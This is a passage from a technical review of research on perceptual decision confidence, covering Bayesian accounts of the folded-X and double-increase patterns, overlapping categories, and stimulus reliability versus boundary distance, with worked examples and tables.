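The ratings showed the folded X pattern, rising with the strength of motion on correct choices and falling with it on errors. The pattern was very similar with the blank screen and the continued motion, and the data favoured no difference between the two conditions by about 20 to 1.

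Ratings also predicted a wider range of accuracy than reaction times did. People were right on 94% of the choices they called certainly correct and 23% of those they called certainly wrong. Reaction times predicted accuracy only between about 60% and 90%. Ratings remained related to accuracy after Desender and colleagues accounted for the strength of motion. The relationship was positive for all 28 people and statistically significant for 23.

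Confidence should not fall below 0.5 without new evidence, so the 23% suggests that people kept processing evidence after choosing. Continued motion had no greater effect than a blank screen, so Desender and colleagues think this evidence came from a short-lived memory of the dots already seen. They note that they did not reward accurate ratings, so people may have had little reason to watch the extra motion.

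Later evidence also makes the falling arm of the folded X steeper. In the odour task with σ = 1, a typical error on a mixture at s = 2 comes from a reading 0.37 on the wrong side, which gives a confidence of 0.64. If a second, equally noisy reading then equals the true value of 2, the probability that the original choice was correct falls to 0.12. On an even mixture, a second reading is as likely to support the choice as to oppose it, so new evidence lowers confidence in errors mainly when the stimulus is strong. Desender and colleagues' ratings fit the Bayesian definition if x includes this later evidence, but they do not measure how confident people were when they chose.

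### Choice and confidence in one eye movement

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tried to measure confidence at that moment. Six people watched moving dots for as long as they wanted, then reported both their decision and their confidence with a single eye movement. They looked at one of two long horizontal bars to indicate whether the dots were moving up or down, and where they looked along the bar showed how confident they were. The dots vanished when their eyes began to move.

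Confidence on correct choices rose with the strength of motion, as usual. Confidence on errors also rose in five of the six people, the double-increase pattern. Sanders and colleagues describe the same results as more mixed, with confidence on errors falling in some people, staying flat in some and rising in others.

Confidence was also lower after slower decisions, even when the motion was equally strong. Kiani and colleagues explain both findings with a model that keeps a running total of evidence for each direction. The first total to reach a bound determines the choice. The observer's confidence depends on how far behind the other total is and on how long the decision took. As in Drugowitsch and colleagues' simulation, strong motion makes even wrong decisions faster on average, and so raises confidence in them.

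This model still calculates the probability of being correct, but it uses both the losing total and the time taken, so the size of a single reading no longer determines confidence. It also breaks the assumption of percept monotonicity, because errors no longer come increasingly from low-confidence evidence as trials get easier. The rise in confidence on errors therefore counts against the standard model but does not refute the Bayesian definition.

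To test whether time itself affects confidence, Kiani and colleagues lengthened decisions without giving people useful new evidence. On half the trials with the two weakest motion strengths, they inserted 0.16 seconds of the preceding frames played in reverse, which roughly cancelled the evidence from those frames. The five people in this experiment took about 0.22 seconds longer to decide on average. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but confidence fell significantly in four of them, by about as much as expected from the longer decision times.

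The reversed motion could not cancel random activity in the brain, and Kiani and colleagues saw a slight trend towards lower accuracy. But in four of the five people, they found that this trend was too small to explain the drop in confidence. They also found that time alone could not explain confidence, which is compatible with Sanders and colleagues' rejection of a rule based only on reaction time.

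The two groups still need to explain why confidence on errors moved in opposite directions. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the method of reporting made the difference. In their task, the clicks stopped before people rated their confidence, so people could consider all the evidence first. When people reported with a single eye movement, they may have been working out their confidence while evidence was still arriving. The experimenter's measure of difficulty would then not match the evidence people used.

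Kiani and colleagues had chosen the single movement for nearly the opposite reason, because they wanted the choice and the confidence to rest on the same information. People don't use roughly the last 0.3 seconds of motion in the choice, but they could use it in a later rating. Kiani and colleagues expected that separate reports might weaken or even reverse the rising trend on errors, because people could reconsider between the two.

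The click task did not entirely avoid this problem. Sanders found that clicks in the last 0.15 seconds before the button press had no detectable influence on the choice, and concluded that confidence used evidence gathered both during and after the choice. Confidence on errors may therefore have fallen partly because of evidence gathered after the choice, as it probably did in Desender and colleagues' experiment.

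In the clearest test, the same people would judge the same stimuli and report confidence both ways. Desender and colleagues included blocks in which people gave their choice and confidence with a single key press, but left these blocks out of the analysis because people could not use that response to report that they had made an error.

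## When categories overlap: Bayesian observers without the patterns

In *Limitations of Proposed Signatures of Bayesian Confidence* (2018), Adler and Ma showed that an observer can apply Bayes' rule flawlessly and produce neither the folded X nor the average of 0.75 on neutral trials. Hangya and colleagues call these patterns "necessary signatures" of decision confidence, but an animal that lacks them could still be computing the probability of being correct.

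Their counterexamples depend on what makes an answer right. In the odour task, the sign of s determines the right answer, because a mixture with more A than B is always an A mixture. *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks* contrasts two judgements about animals. The first is whether an animal is running faster than a given speed, which is like the odour task because the animal's speed alone determines the right answer. The second is whether a distant shape is a predator, which the shape alone does not determine, because some harmless animals look like predators. Similarly, sharper eyesight would not help a radiologist distinguish a tumour from a harmless cyst that looks exactly like it.

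The odour task has this property if the observer sniffs a sample from one of two bottles, A and B, whose contents vary, and says which bottle it came from. Samples from bottle A average s = +1 and samples from bottle B average s = −1, each with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.7. Adler and Ma use these category distributions in their main example for the folded X. About 8% of the samples from bottle A contain more of odour B than of odour A, and the reverse is true of bottle B, so an observer with a perfect nose would still pick the wrong bottle equally often.

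The noise σ is no longer the unit of measurement here. The readings from each bottle vary both because the samples differ and because of the noise, so their total variance is 0.49 + σ². If the two bottles are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x| / (0.49 + σ²)))

The best policy is still to answer by the sign of x, and confidence still rises with the size of x.

### The hidden step behind 0.75

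For a positive reading, the proof that neutral trials have an average confidence of 0.75 replaces the probability that A is right with the probability that s is above zero, and then with a point on the cumulative distribution of the noise:

P(A | x) = P(s > 0 | x) = F(x)

The first equals sign holds only if every A stimulus lies above zero and every B stimulus below it. In general, the observer has to average over all the stimuli that could have produced the reading:

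P(A | x) = ∫ P(A | s) p(s | x) ds

When the categories do not overlap, P(A | s) jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0, and the integral is the share of the posterior above zero. For the two bottles, P(A | s) increases gradually. It is 0.5 at s = 0, because an even mixture is equally likely to come from either bottle, and rises to 0.89 at s = 0.5 and 0.98 at s = 1.

The second equals sign relies on Hangya and colleagues' assumption that the readings are spread evenly over the same range as the stimuli. But noise pushes some readings past the ends of that range. This hardly matters if the range is wide compared with σ. If the range is narrow, average confidence drops, as in the earlier case of mixtures running only from −σ to +σ. Adler and Ma therefore conclude that the 0.75 signature requires categories that do not overlap and noise that is very low relative to the stimulus range.

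When categories overlap, average confidence on even mixtures falls as noise decreases. An observer with very little noise who sniffs an even mixture gets a reading close to zero, correctly infers that the mixture was nearly even, and knows that such a mixture could have come from either bottle, so their confidence is close to 0.5. For the two bottles, average confidence on even mixtures is 0.73 when σ is 0.7, 0.68 at 0.3, 0.58 at 0.1 and 0.54 at 0.05.

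A slight overlap has the same effect once the noise is small enough. Suppose the mixtures are uniformly distributed over a wide range, but the A category extends a small distance w below zero and the B category the same distance above it. If σ is ten times w, average confidence on even mixtures is 0.74, almost the same as without the overlap. It falls to 0.63 if σ equals w and to 0.54 if σ is half of w. The effect depends on the size of the overlap relative to the noise, so an overlap that barely changes one observer's confidence can remove the signature in another observer with a better sense of smell.

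Hangya and colleagues warned that the figure of 0.75 depends on uniform stimuli, but they did not mention overlap.

Categories that don't otherwise overlap can still share the neutral stimulus. Rausch and Zehetleitner simulated experiments in which difficulty takes only a few values, one of them neutral, and found average confidence on neutral trials below 0.75. In the simplest case, there are two levels of difficulty and half the trials are neutral. If the other trials lie 10σ from the boundary, the observer can recognise every neutral trial, and confidence on those trials is 0.50. If the other trials lie 2σ from the boundary, average confidence on neutral trials is 0.63. With more levels, this average approaches 0.75, provided that the easiest trials are easy enough.

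Rausch and Zehetleitner note that studies relying on the folded X have typically varied difficulty in discrete steps. Lak and colleagues' rats, for example, sniffed seven mixtures. If the mixtures were equally common, a Bayesian rat with the noise estimated in that experiment would have an average confidence of 0.68 on the 50:50 mixture. Checking for a value of exactly 0.75 is therefore a poor test even in well-designed experiments, and it is also hard to infer a probability from a rating or a waiting time.

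### What the observer believes about the categories

An observer calculates confidence from their beliefs about the categories. The readings on neutral trials depend only on the noise, so the true categories affect average confidence on these trials only by shaping those beliefs. Someone who believes that the categories are wide, uniform and separate will therefore average 0.75 on even mixtures, even if the mixtures come from the two bottles. Someone in the original odour task who imagines two bottles will average less than 0.75, although the real categories do not overlap.

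This is a practical problem because experimenters control the categories but not what people believe about them. People may bring expectations from daily life, where categories often overlap, and a few hundred trials may not be enough to correct them. An average of 0.60 on neutral trials could then come from a Bayesian observer with mistaken beliefs or from someone who isn't using Bayes' rule. Such beliefs can be estimated from the data. *Modality independent or modality specific?* does this by letting each person's assumed category distributions differ from the real ones. But this requires fitting a full model, which the signatures were supposed to make unnecessary.

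The folded X depends much less on beliefs. The true categories determine which answers are errors, and if they do not overlap, errors occur only when noise carries the reading across the boundary. Any observer whose confidence rises with the size of the reading, even one who wrongly believes the categories overlap, will then be less confident in errors about easier stimuli than in errors about harder ones.

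### Errors that noise did not cause

Adler and Ma found that the folded X appears with the two bottles only when the noise, σ, is above about 0.6. Below that, confidence on errors no longer falls steadily as the stimulus gets further from zero, and at very low noise it rises about as fast as confidence on correct answers.

This happens because overlapping categories allow two different kinds of error. In one kind, a sample from bottle A is mostly odour A, but noise flips the sign of the reading. Errors of this kind are the low-confidence errors of the standard model.

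An error can also occur when the sample is one of the 8% from bottle A that are mostly odour B. The observer perceives it correctly, answers B and is wrong. In these errors, a stronger stimulus produces a stronger reading and higher confidence, just as on correct trials. A sample at s = −1 comes from bottle B 98% of the time, so the observer is right to be nearly certain of B, even though the sample comes from bottle A the other 2% of the time.

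Whether confidence on errors rises or falls depends on the mix of the two. The table compares a low-noise observer with a high-noise one, for samples equally far from even on either side.

| Noise (σ) | Distance from even (absolute value of s) | Accuracy | Errors with s on the wrong side | Mean confidence, correct answers | Mean confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |
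| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 | over 99% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 8% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

When σ is 1, noise causes most of the errors and the folded X appears. When σ is 0.2, noise almost never flips a sample at s = 1, so nearly every error comes from a misleading sample. Confidence then rises with distance from even for both errors and correct answers, which is the double-increase pattern. Both observers use the same formula and are perfectly calibrated.

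The 0.75 signature therefore needs separate categories and low noise, while the folded X needs either separate categories or high noise. An animal's folded X might disappear as the animal improves with practice, even though it still computes confidence the same way.

### The assumption that fails

These results do not contradict the theorem about the folded X. One of its assumptions, belief independence, still holds, because the same reading and choice give the same confidence whatever the stimulus was. The distance from even still counts as discriminability under Hangya and colleagues' definition, because accuracy rises with it.

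The assumption that fails is percept monotonicity, which requires errors to come increasingly from low-confidence readings as trials get easier. For the observer with σ = 0.2, they come increasingly from high-confidence readings instead. Confidence is above 0.9 on 0.4% of errors when the mixture is even, on about 33% when it is 0.5 from even, and on 98% when it is 1 from even.

Percept monotonicity therefore restricts the category distributions as well as the noise, which is easy to miss because the assumption is stated only in terms of readings and confidence. Bayes' rule does not require this assumption. The theorem shows that the folded X must appear if percept monotonicity holds, so an experimenter who finds no folded X still has to ask whether the assumption was reasonable for the task.

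The other two patterns still hold when the categories overlap. Confidence equals accuracy at every level of confidence, because that proof requires only that the observer's probabilities are the true ones. At a fixed distance from even, larger readings still lead to more accurate choices, because they are more likely to have the same sign as the stimulus, and samples with that sign are more likely to come from the matching bottle. But this effect can be very small. With σ = 0.2 and samples 0.5 from even, almost all readings have the right sign, and accuracy levels off at 88% however strong the reading is.

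### Plotting one category at a time

Folding the plot is much of the reason the patterns are missing. It groups samples at s = −1 with samples at s = +1 because they are equally far from even. But among errors on bottle A, the ones at s = −1 come from misleading samples and the ones at s = +1 come from noise.

Adler and Ma's remedy is to take only the trials from one true category and plot confidence against s with its sign. For bottle A, confidence on correct answers should then rise as s goes from negative to positive, and confidence on errors should fall. This holds at every noise level. With σ = 0.2, the averages are:

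| Stimulus from bottle A (s) | Mean confidence, correct answers | Mean confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

An error on bottle A always means the observer answered B. As s increases, the readings that lead to B are increasingly those that noise has pushed just below zero, so they give less confidence. The observer never sees the bottle's label, so it has no further effect. Plotting the trials by answer instead of by true category therefore gives the same two lines, which form the original, unfolded X.

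The unfolded plot needs plenty of data because some of the trials it relies on are rare. With σ = 0.2, the observer misclassifies only 0.6% of the samples from bottle A at s = 0.5, and only 0.2% of all samples from A fall at s = −1 or below. The prediction is also modest. Confidence only has to rise with the evidence for the chosen answer, which an observer could achieve without calculating any probability.

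### Which experiments are safe

Overlap is not a problem in experiments where the stimulus determines the right answer. In the odour experiments with rats, the dominant odour decided which port gave water. In Sanders and colleagues' quiz, one country had more people, and in Cai and colleagues' experiment with monkeys, one picture was sharper. If the folded X were missing from any of these experiments, overlapping categories could not explain its absence, though a violation of one of the other assumptions might.

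Adler and Ma's own experiments used overlapping categories. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, people judged which of two categories a tilted stimulus came from. Each category was a normal distribution of tilts, so some tilts could belong to either. A folded X, or the lack of one, would be little evidence of whether those people were Bayesian unless a model had first predicted the pattern for each person's noise level.

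Some designs are harder to classify because the stimulus is partly random. In Sanders and colleagues' click task, for example, if the clicks arrive independently at average rates of 52 a second in one ear and 48 in the other, the slower stream will have produced more clicks after one second on about a third of trials. When an experimenter scores answers by the underlying rate but measures difficulty by the clicks actually heard, the two categories overlap, and a listener who counts perfectly will sometimes be wrong. Scoring answers by the clicks heard removes the overlap. The same question arises with moving dots if the experimenter measures the motion actually shown instead of the nominal strength. Sanders and colleagues found the folded X in every listener, so any overlap was too small, relative to the listeners' noise, to hide it.

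Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, relied on Adler and Ma's distinction when they looked for the signatures in AI models that answer questions about images and text. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores a model gives its two possible answers. In one task, the models chose which of two noisy patches had the higher contrast. The experimenters scaled each patch to an exact contrast, so the right answer never depended on chance. Because the models they ran themselves always give the same scores for the same image, the experimenters varied irrelevant details, such as the random pattern in each patch, as a substitute for internal noise.

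Kumaran and colleagues found the folded X in every combination of model and simple visual task they analysed except one, in which confidence on errors stayed flat. They also found it when two of the models compared the populations of cities, although one of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was right on only 61.8% of the pairs. They cite Adler and Ma to argue that the folded X is a robust prediction in tasks like these, where a boundary separates the categories. That is a fair reading of the critique, but it leaves out half of it. When categories don't overlap, a Bayesian observer who meets the other assumptions should show the pattern, but many observers who are not Bayesian may show it too. Kumaran and colleagues accept this and say that their results cannot distinguish a posterior probability from raw evidence strength.

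Kumaran and colleagues also had two models answer questions about blurred pictures of objects, such as whether two groups contained equal numbers. The folded X did not appear. Confidence on errors was flat in three of the four analyses and rose in the other. They do not count this as a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it changes the models' internal evidence. Adler and Ma's work supports that caution. But if a pattern's absence from a task is not evidence against the Bayesian account, its presence there would have been only weak evidence for the account.

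## What changes when the observer can tell how hard the trial is

The folded X depends on the observer not knowing how hard each trial is, which is why Hangya and colleagues restrict their theorem to experiments that mix difficulties at random. Even then, the observer can tell from some stimuli how hard the trial is. Rausch and Zehetleitner describe a driver who can't make out the colour of a traffic light but can see that heavy rain is obscuring it.

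### Confidence when the observer knows the difficulty

Suppose the experimenter announces before each sniff how far the mixture will be from even, but not in which direction. The observer then has only two stimuli to consider, +μ and −μ. The normal curve makes the likelihood of a reading x proportional to e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) under the first and to e^(−(x+μ)²/2σ²) under the second. The two squares differ by 4μx, so the likelihoods have the ratio e^(2μx/σ²). If A and B are equally common, confidence is

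c = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μ|x|/σ²))

With σ = 1, the readings that cause errors lie on average 0.64 beyond the boundary when μ = 0.5 and 0.37 beyond it when μ = 2. The formula gives a confidence of about 0.65 for the first reading and 0.82 for the second. The weaker reading gets more confidence because the formula multiplies the reading by μ, and μ grows fourfold while the average error reading shrinks by less than half.

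An observer who knows that the mixture is at either +2 or −2 has good reason to conclude from a reading of −0.37 that it is at −2. A mixture at −2 would need noise of +1.63 to produce that reading, but a mixture at +2 would need noise of −2.37, which is much rarer.

These figures give the confidence for an average error reading. Averaging confidence over all the errors gives slightly different numbers and the same trend:

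| Distance from even (μ) | Accuracy | Mean confidence, correct answers | Mean confidence, errors | Mean confidence, errors, if difficulty is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Confidence now rises with discriminability on both correct answers and errors, which is called the double-increase pattern. On neutral trials, the observer knows the answer is a guess, so confidence is 0.50. Because the observer sorts trials by difficulty as the experimenter does, confidence averaged over all answers equals accuracy at every difficulty, and the hard-easy effect disappears.

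### A second reading, for difficulty

Observers rarely know the difficulty exactly. In Rausch and Zehetleitner's general model, they receive two noisy readings on each trial. One is x, which bears on the answer. The other, here called v, shows how easy the trial is but favours neither answer. It might come from the contrast of an image or from how long the image stayed on the screen. Bayes' rule weights each possible difficulty, d, by how common it is and how well it fits v:

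P(A | x, v) ∝ Σ P(d) p(v | d) p(x | A, d)

The sum runs over all difficulties. The sign ∝ means "proportional to," so the observer makes the same calculation for B, then divides each result by the total of the two.

For example, suppose the mixtures lie 0.5 or 2 from even, equally often, with σ = 1. A reading of x = −0.4 leads to the answer B. Confidence is 0.64 if the observer has no other information about difficulty, 0.60 if the observer knows the trial is hard and 0.83 if the observer knows it is easy. If v is three times as likely on easy trials as on hard ones, confidence is 0.69. This is still closer to the value for hard trials because a weak x is itself a sign that the trial is hard.

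Rausch and Zehetleitner simulated 36 experiments of four million trials each, combining nine distributions of difficulty with four levels of noise in v. When v was precise, the Bayesian observer showed the double-increase pattern, and confidence on neutral trials was close to 0.5. When the noise in v was ten times the noise in x, the observer showed the folded X instead. As the noise in v increased between these extremes, the slope of the line for errors changed gradually from positive to negative, so a flat line is also compatible with Bayes' rule.

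They also scored how well confidence predicted whether each choice was correct. Using v improved the score when v was precise and never made it worse. In these simulations, the double-increase pattern comes from using all the available evidence, although some researchers had taken it as a sign of a mental shortcut.

The result matters for studies that look for confidence in the brain by searching for activity that follows the folded X. In a task where people can see how hard a trial is, this search would miss neurons that carry the posterior probability and could find neurons that respond only to the strength of x, which is one part of what determines confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner therefore advise researchers to measure how confidence behaves in each task before looking for its neural correlates.

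Drugowitsch and colleagues warn against using accuracy at each difficulty as a stand-in for confidence. Their warning also applies to the 2008 odour experiment by Kepecs and colleagues, which related the firing of orbitofrontal neurons to accuracy on each mixture. The experiment's main findings still hold because they required only that accuracy and confidence be correlated.

The general model may also explain why earlier experiments on people disagreed. Rausch and Zehetleitner found three experiments with the double-increase pattern, all of which varied difficulty through a feature that did not determine the answer. Two changed the share of dots moving together, and the third changed how soon a second image masked the first. The experiments with a folded X instead changed the balance of evidence between the answers, for example by varying the click rates in the two ears.

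Sanders and colleagues' explanation relies on the timing of the report. It does not fit the masking experiment, because confidence on errors rose whether people rated it with the choice or afterwards. People also could not have been relying on their own speed, because the time they took on errors was unrelated to difficulty.

### Seeing the noise but not the distance

A trial can be hard because the stimulus lies close to the boundary or because it is unclear. Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, propose a way to separate the two. For example, people could be asked for the exact tilt of some stripes instead of whether they lean left or right of a line. Faint stripes would make both tasks harder, but moving the tilt closer to the line would make only the left-or-right judgement harder.

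People can often see directly that a stimulus is faint or noisy, but they can judge its distance from the boundary only from the reading x. In many visual experiments, the observer therefore knows σ on each trial but not |s|, which puts these experiments between the standard model and the case of known difficulty.

To see what Bayes' rule implies for such an observer, suppose the stimuli lie 0.5, 1 or 2 from the boundary on either side, all equally often. The noise is 1 on half the trials and 2 on the other half, and the observer can tell which it is on each trial.

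| Trials | Accuracy | Mean confidence, all answers | Mean confidence, correct answers | Mean confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 2, all distances | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Noise 1, all distances | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Noise 1, distance 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Noise 1, distance 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Noise 1, distance 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

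The same Bayesian observer thus shows the double-increase pattern when the experimenter compares noise levels and the folded X when the experimenter compares distances. Average confidence rises as much as accuracy when noise decreases, but only about half as much as accuracy when distance increases, because the observer cannot group trials by distance.

Two stimuli of equal difficulty can also give unequal confidence. Accuracy is 69% both at a distance of 0.5 with noise of 1 and at a distance of 1 with noise of 2, but average confidence is 0.77 for the weak, clear stimulus and 0.70 for the strong, noisy one. The noisy stimulus gives lower confidence on both correct answers and errors.

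These predictions depend on the range of distances. If every distance over a very wide range is equally likely, confidence is Φ(|x|/σ), as before. Halving the noise from 2 to 1 then lowers average confidence in errors at s = 1 from 0.71 to 0.68, so changes in noise also produce a folded X. This observer learns little about difficulty from knowing the noise, because most of the possible stimuli would be easy at either noise level.

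### Strong but mixed colours

Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), in *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, compared the two sources of difficulty in people. Twenty participants saw eight coloured shapes for 0.16 seconds and judged whether their average colour was more red or more blue. The average could be near the boundary between red and blue or far from it, and the eight colours could be similar or varied. After each choice, they rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct".

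During training, Boldt and colleagues adjusted the colours so that a weak average with similar colours was about as hard to judge as a strong average with varied colours. In the main experiment, people made 14.9% errors with the weak, similar colours and 11.9% with the strong, varied ones, though they took slightly longer on the varied ones. Despite making fewer errors with the varied colours, they were less confident about them, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

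Accuracy and response time together accounted for most of the effect of the average colour on confidence, but they did not account for the effect of variability. Once they were included, the average colour had no significant additional effect. People also showed a hard-easy effect when the average colour changed, but not when the variability did.

The experiment by Boldt and colleagues shows that people take reliability into account, which rules out any explanation based on the size of x alone. Boldt and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a direct readout of the evidence behind the choice and that people use reliability as an extra cue. They suggest that reliability may be easier for the brain to read, because judging the strength of the evidence requires a comparison with a boundary. But the Bayesian observer in the table above also takes reliability into account and would show the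 same results, including lower confidence for strong, noisy stimuli and a hard-easy effect only for distance.

### Confidence mixed with precision

Alternatively, some people may report a blend of confidence and what Pouget and colleagues call certainty. Navajas and colleagues (2017) had people judge the average tilt of a sequence of striped patches, and varied how much the tilts differed within each sequence. For about half the participants, confidence reflected both the estimated probability of being correct and Fisher information.

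Fisher information measures how precisely a reading can locate a stimulus. If a small change in s would make the reading much more or less probable, the reading carries a lot of information about s. Formally, it is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood:

I(s) = E[ (d log p(x | s) / ds)² ]

For normal noise this equals 1/σ², so halving the noise makes it four times as large. It doesn't depend on the boundary or on whether the choice is right. Someone who added it to the probability of being correct would therefore be more confident in clear stimuli even when wrong, and could show the double-increase pattern. According to Rausch and Zehetleitner, some participants showed this pattern and others showed the folded X.

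In their critique of the signatures, Adler and Ma replied that a Bayesian observer's confidence need not show diverging lines for correct answers and errors when the experimenter varies the noise. For example, under the formula for known difficulty, if the average tilt always lies 1 unit from the boundary, halving the noise from 2 to 1 raises the observer's average confidence in errors from 0.64 to 0.71. A rise in confidence on errors therefore does not show that someone added Fisher information.

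In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma also point out that Navajas and colleagues calculated the probability of being correct from a non-Bayesian decision rule and did not fit a Bayesian model. Adler and Ma tested a weighted average of precision and the Bayesian probability on their own data and rejected it. Their task was different, so this result does not settle why participants in the 2017 experiment differed from one another.

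### Tilt and four other features

Boldt and colleagues varied reliability in only one way, so their result might apply only to mixed colours. Fung, Shekhar and colleagues (2025), in *Similarities and differences in the effects of different stimulus manipulations*, compared several stimulus features in one task. People recruited online judged whether a striped patch was tilted left or right of a 45° line, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

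In their first experiment, Fung and colleagues analyzed data from 28 people. They used three levels of each of four features: the tilt away from 45°, the size of the patch, how long it appeared (from 0.033 to 0.5 seconds) and the amount of visual noise. They set the tilts at half, one and two times each person's threshold, which averaged about 3.4°. In each condition they changed one feature and kept the others at their middle level, and they presented all conditions in random order over 720 trials.

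The second experiment varied the fineness of the stripes instead of duration, which had hardly affected accuracy or confidence. It used two levels of each feature in all 16 combinations, for 1,600 trials over two days. The analysis included 29 people.

The table gives the change in confidence ratings on errors with each step towards an easier condition.

| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
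|---|---|---|
| Size | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| Visual noise | +0.37 | +0.18 |
| Duration | +0.07 (not significant) | – |
| Fineness of stripes | – | +0.16 |
| Tilt | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.11 |

Confidence ratings for correct answers rose with every feature. Tilt produced a clear folded X in the second experiment and a hint of one in the first. The other features raised confidence even when people were wrong, though the trend for duration was uncertain.

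Tilt also had an unusually small effect on confidence relative to its effect on accuracy. Fung and colleagues measured performance by d′, which equals 2|s|/σ for two mirror-image stimuli in the standard model. In the first experiment, ratings rose by 0.68 per unit of d′ when size changed and by 0.87 when noise changed, but by only 0.22 when tilt changed. In the second, they rose by between 0.60 and 0.70 for size, stripes and noise, compared with 0.26 for tilt.

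In the second experiment, a larger tilt improved d′ more when the other features were at their easy levels. Fung and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism. But the formula for d′ predicts this result if size, noise and stripe width all affect σ, because the same increase in |s| adds more to |s|/σ when σ is small.

It is not clear which property of tilt makes it different. Tilt determined the right answer, but it was also hard to notice. In a further test, when people tried to tell the three levels of each feature apart, they were right 32.7% of the time for tilt, no better than guessing, and more than 70% of the time for each of the other features. People had also practised with a wider range of tilts, but this is a less likely explanation because the main differences appeared in both halves of each experiment.

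Fung and colleagues suggest a task in which people judge size. If only the feature that determines the answer produces the folded X, then size should produce it in this task and tilt should not. The task could also vary how easily people notice the levels of size, which would separate the two explanations.

### Sorting the same trials in two ways

Xue and colleagues tested boundary distance and reliability directly. Their first experiment analysed data from 55 people, who saw a striped patch for 0.1 seconds and judged its tilt relative to 45°. Three tilts, scaled to each person's threshold, appeared at three levels of contrast in random order over 900 trials. The second experiment analysed data from 17 people and used moving dots. It varied the direction of motion instead of the tilt, and 30%, 40% or 70% of the dots moved together.

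| | Rise in d′, hardest to easiest | Rise in confidence, hardest to easiest | Change in confidence on errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes: contrast | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.15 |
| Stripes: tilt | 1.23 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Dots: share moving together | 0.63 | 0.55 | +0.16 |
| Dots: tilt | 0.87 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Confidence on correct answers rose in all four cases. The changes on errors were statistically significant for the stripes but not for the dots (p = 0.077 for the share of dots moving together and p = 0.057 for tilt). So the evidence that reliability and distance have opposite effects on errors comes mainly from the first experiment, where higher contrast raised confidence on errors at each of the three tilts.

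Evidence that arrives after the choice can lower confidence in errors, but it cannot be the only reason for the folded X, because the same ratings give the double-increase pattern when sorted by contrast. Kiani and colleagues attributed a rise in confidence on errors to faster decisions. That explanation does not fit this experiment, where people became more confident in their errors on the striped patches as contrast rose but made those errors more slowly.

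People may have used contrast as a visible sign of an easy trial. Xue and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that hid this sign by mixing the stripes with random dots to keep the image's overall contrast the same at every level. Confidence followed the folded X, even though the reliability of the stripes varied. Xue and colleagues also reanalysed data from an experiment that told people how hard each trial would be. The folded X disappeared, but confidence on errors did not clearly rise, as it should have if people used their knowledge of difficulty as Bayes' rule requires.

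Xue and colleagues also asked whether the images alone could explain the human pattern. They trained 30 small artificial neural networks, identical except for their random starting values, to judge the tilt of striped patches. Each network produced one number, whose sign gave the answer and whose size served as its confidence. The networks learned from about 14,000 images with tilts between 0.05° and 2° and the same three contrasts people had seen.

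Contrast affected the networks' confidence more than tilt did, and their accuracy less, as in people. But the networks showed the folded X for both features. Confidence on errors fell with contrast in 29 of the 30 networks and with tilt in all 30. Xue and colleagues conclude that the images and the task alone do not explain human confidence, and that people must use an additional process that standard networks lack.

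The networks' training may explain the difference more simply. Xue and colleagues tested them on tilts of only 0.05°, 0.13° and 0.21° to match human accuracy, but had trained them on tilts up to 2°, almost ten times the largest test tilt. This kind of training pushes the output towards the log odds of the two answers, given the image and the range of images in training. For a Bayesian observer who expects such a wide range, lower noise also reduces confidence in errors, as shown above. The people had also practised on larger tilts, up to 10°, but then completed 900 trials with a narrower range. Training the networks on the test tilts would show whether the range explains the difference.

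### A second reading of the answer

The reading v concerns only the difficulty of a trial. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw consider an observer whose second reading bears on the answer itself. One reading determines the choice and the other informs confidence, perhaps because different parts of the brain handle them or because the second comes later. The two readings share some noise, and their correlation is ρ. Fleming and Daw call this a second-order model because the observer has to judge a decision without direct access to the evidence behind it, just as someone judging another person's choice does.

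In this model, the choice is itself evidence. Suppose the stimulus is at +1 or −1, both readings have noise of 1, and the observer has answered A. If the confidence reading is exactly zero, it favours neither answer. But the choice shows that the other reading was above zero, which is more likely if A is right. Confidence is then

c = Φ( √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)) )

This gives 0.84, the observer's overall accuracy, if the readings are independent. It gives 0.69 if ρ = 0.6, and 0.50 if the readings are identical, because the choice then adds no information.

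The observer can also recognise errors. With ρ = 0.6 and a confidence reading of −1.5, the probability that an answer of A was right is 0.20. If the observer ignored the choice, the probability would be 0.05. Confidence as low as 0.20 is impossible in the standard model, which is the special case in which both readings have equal noise and ρ = 1.

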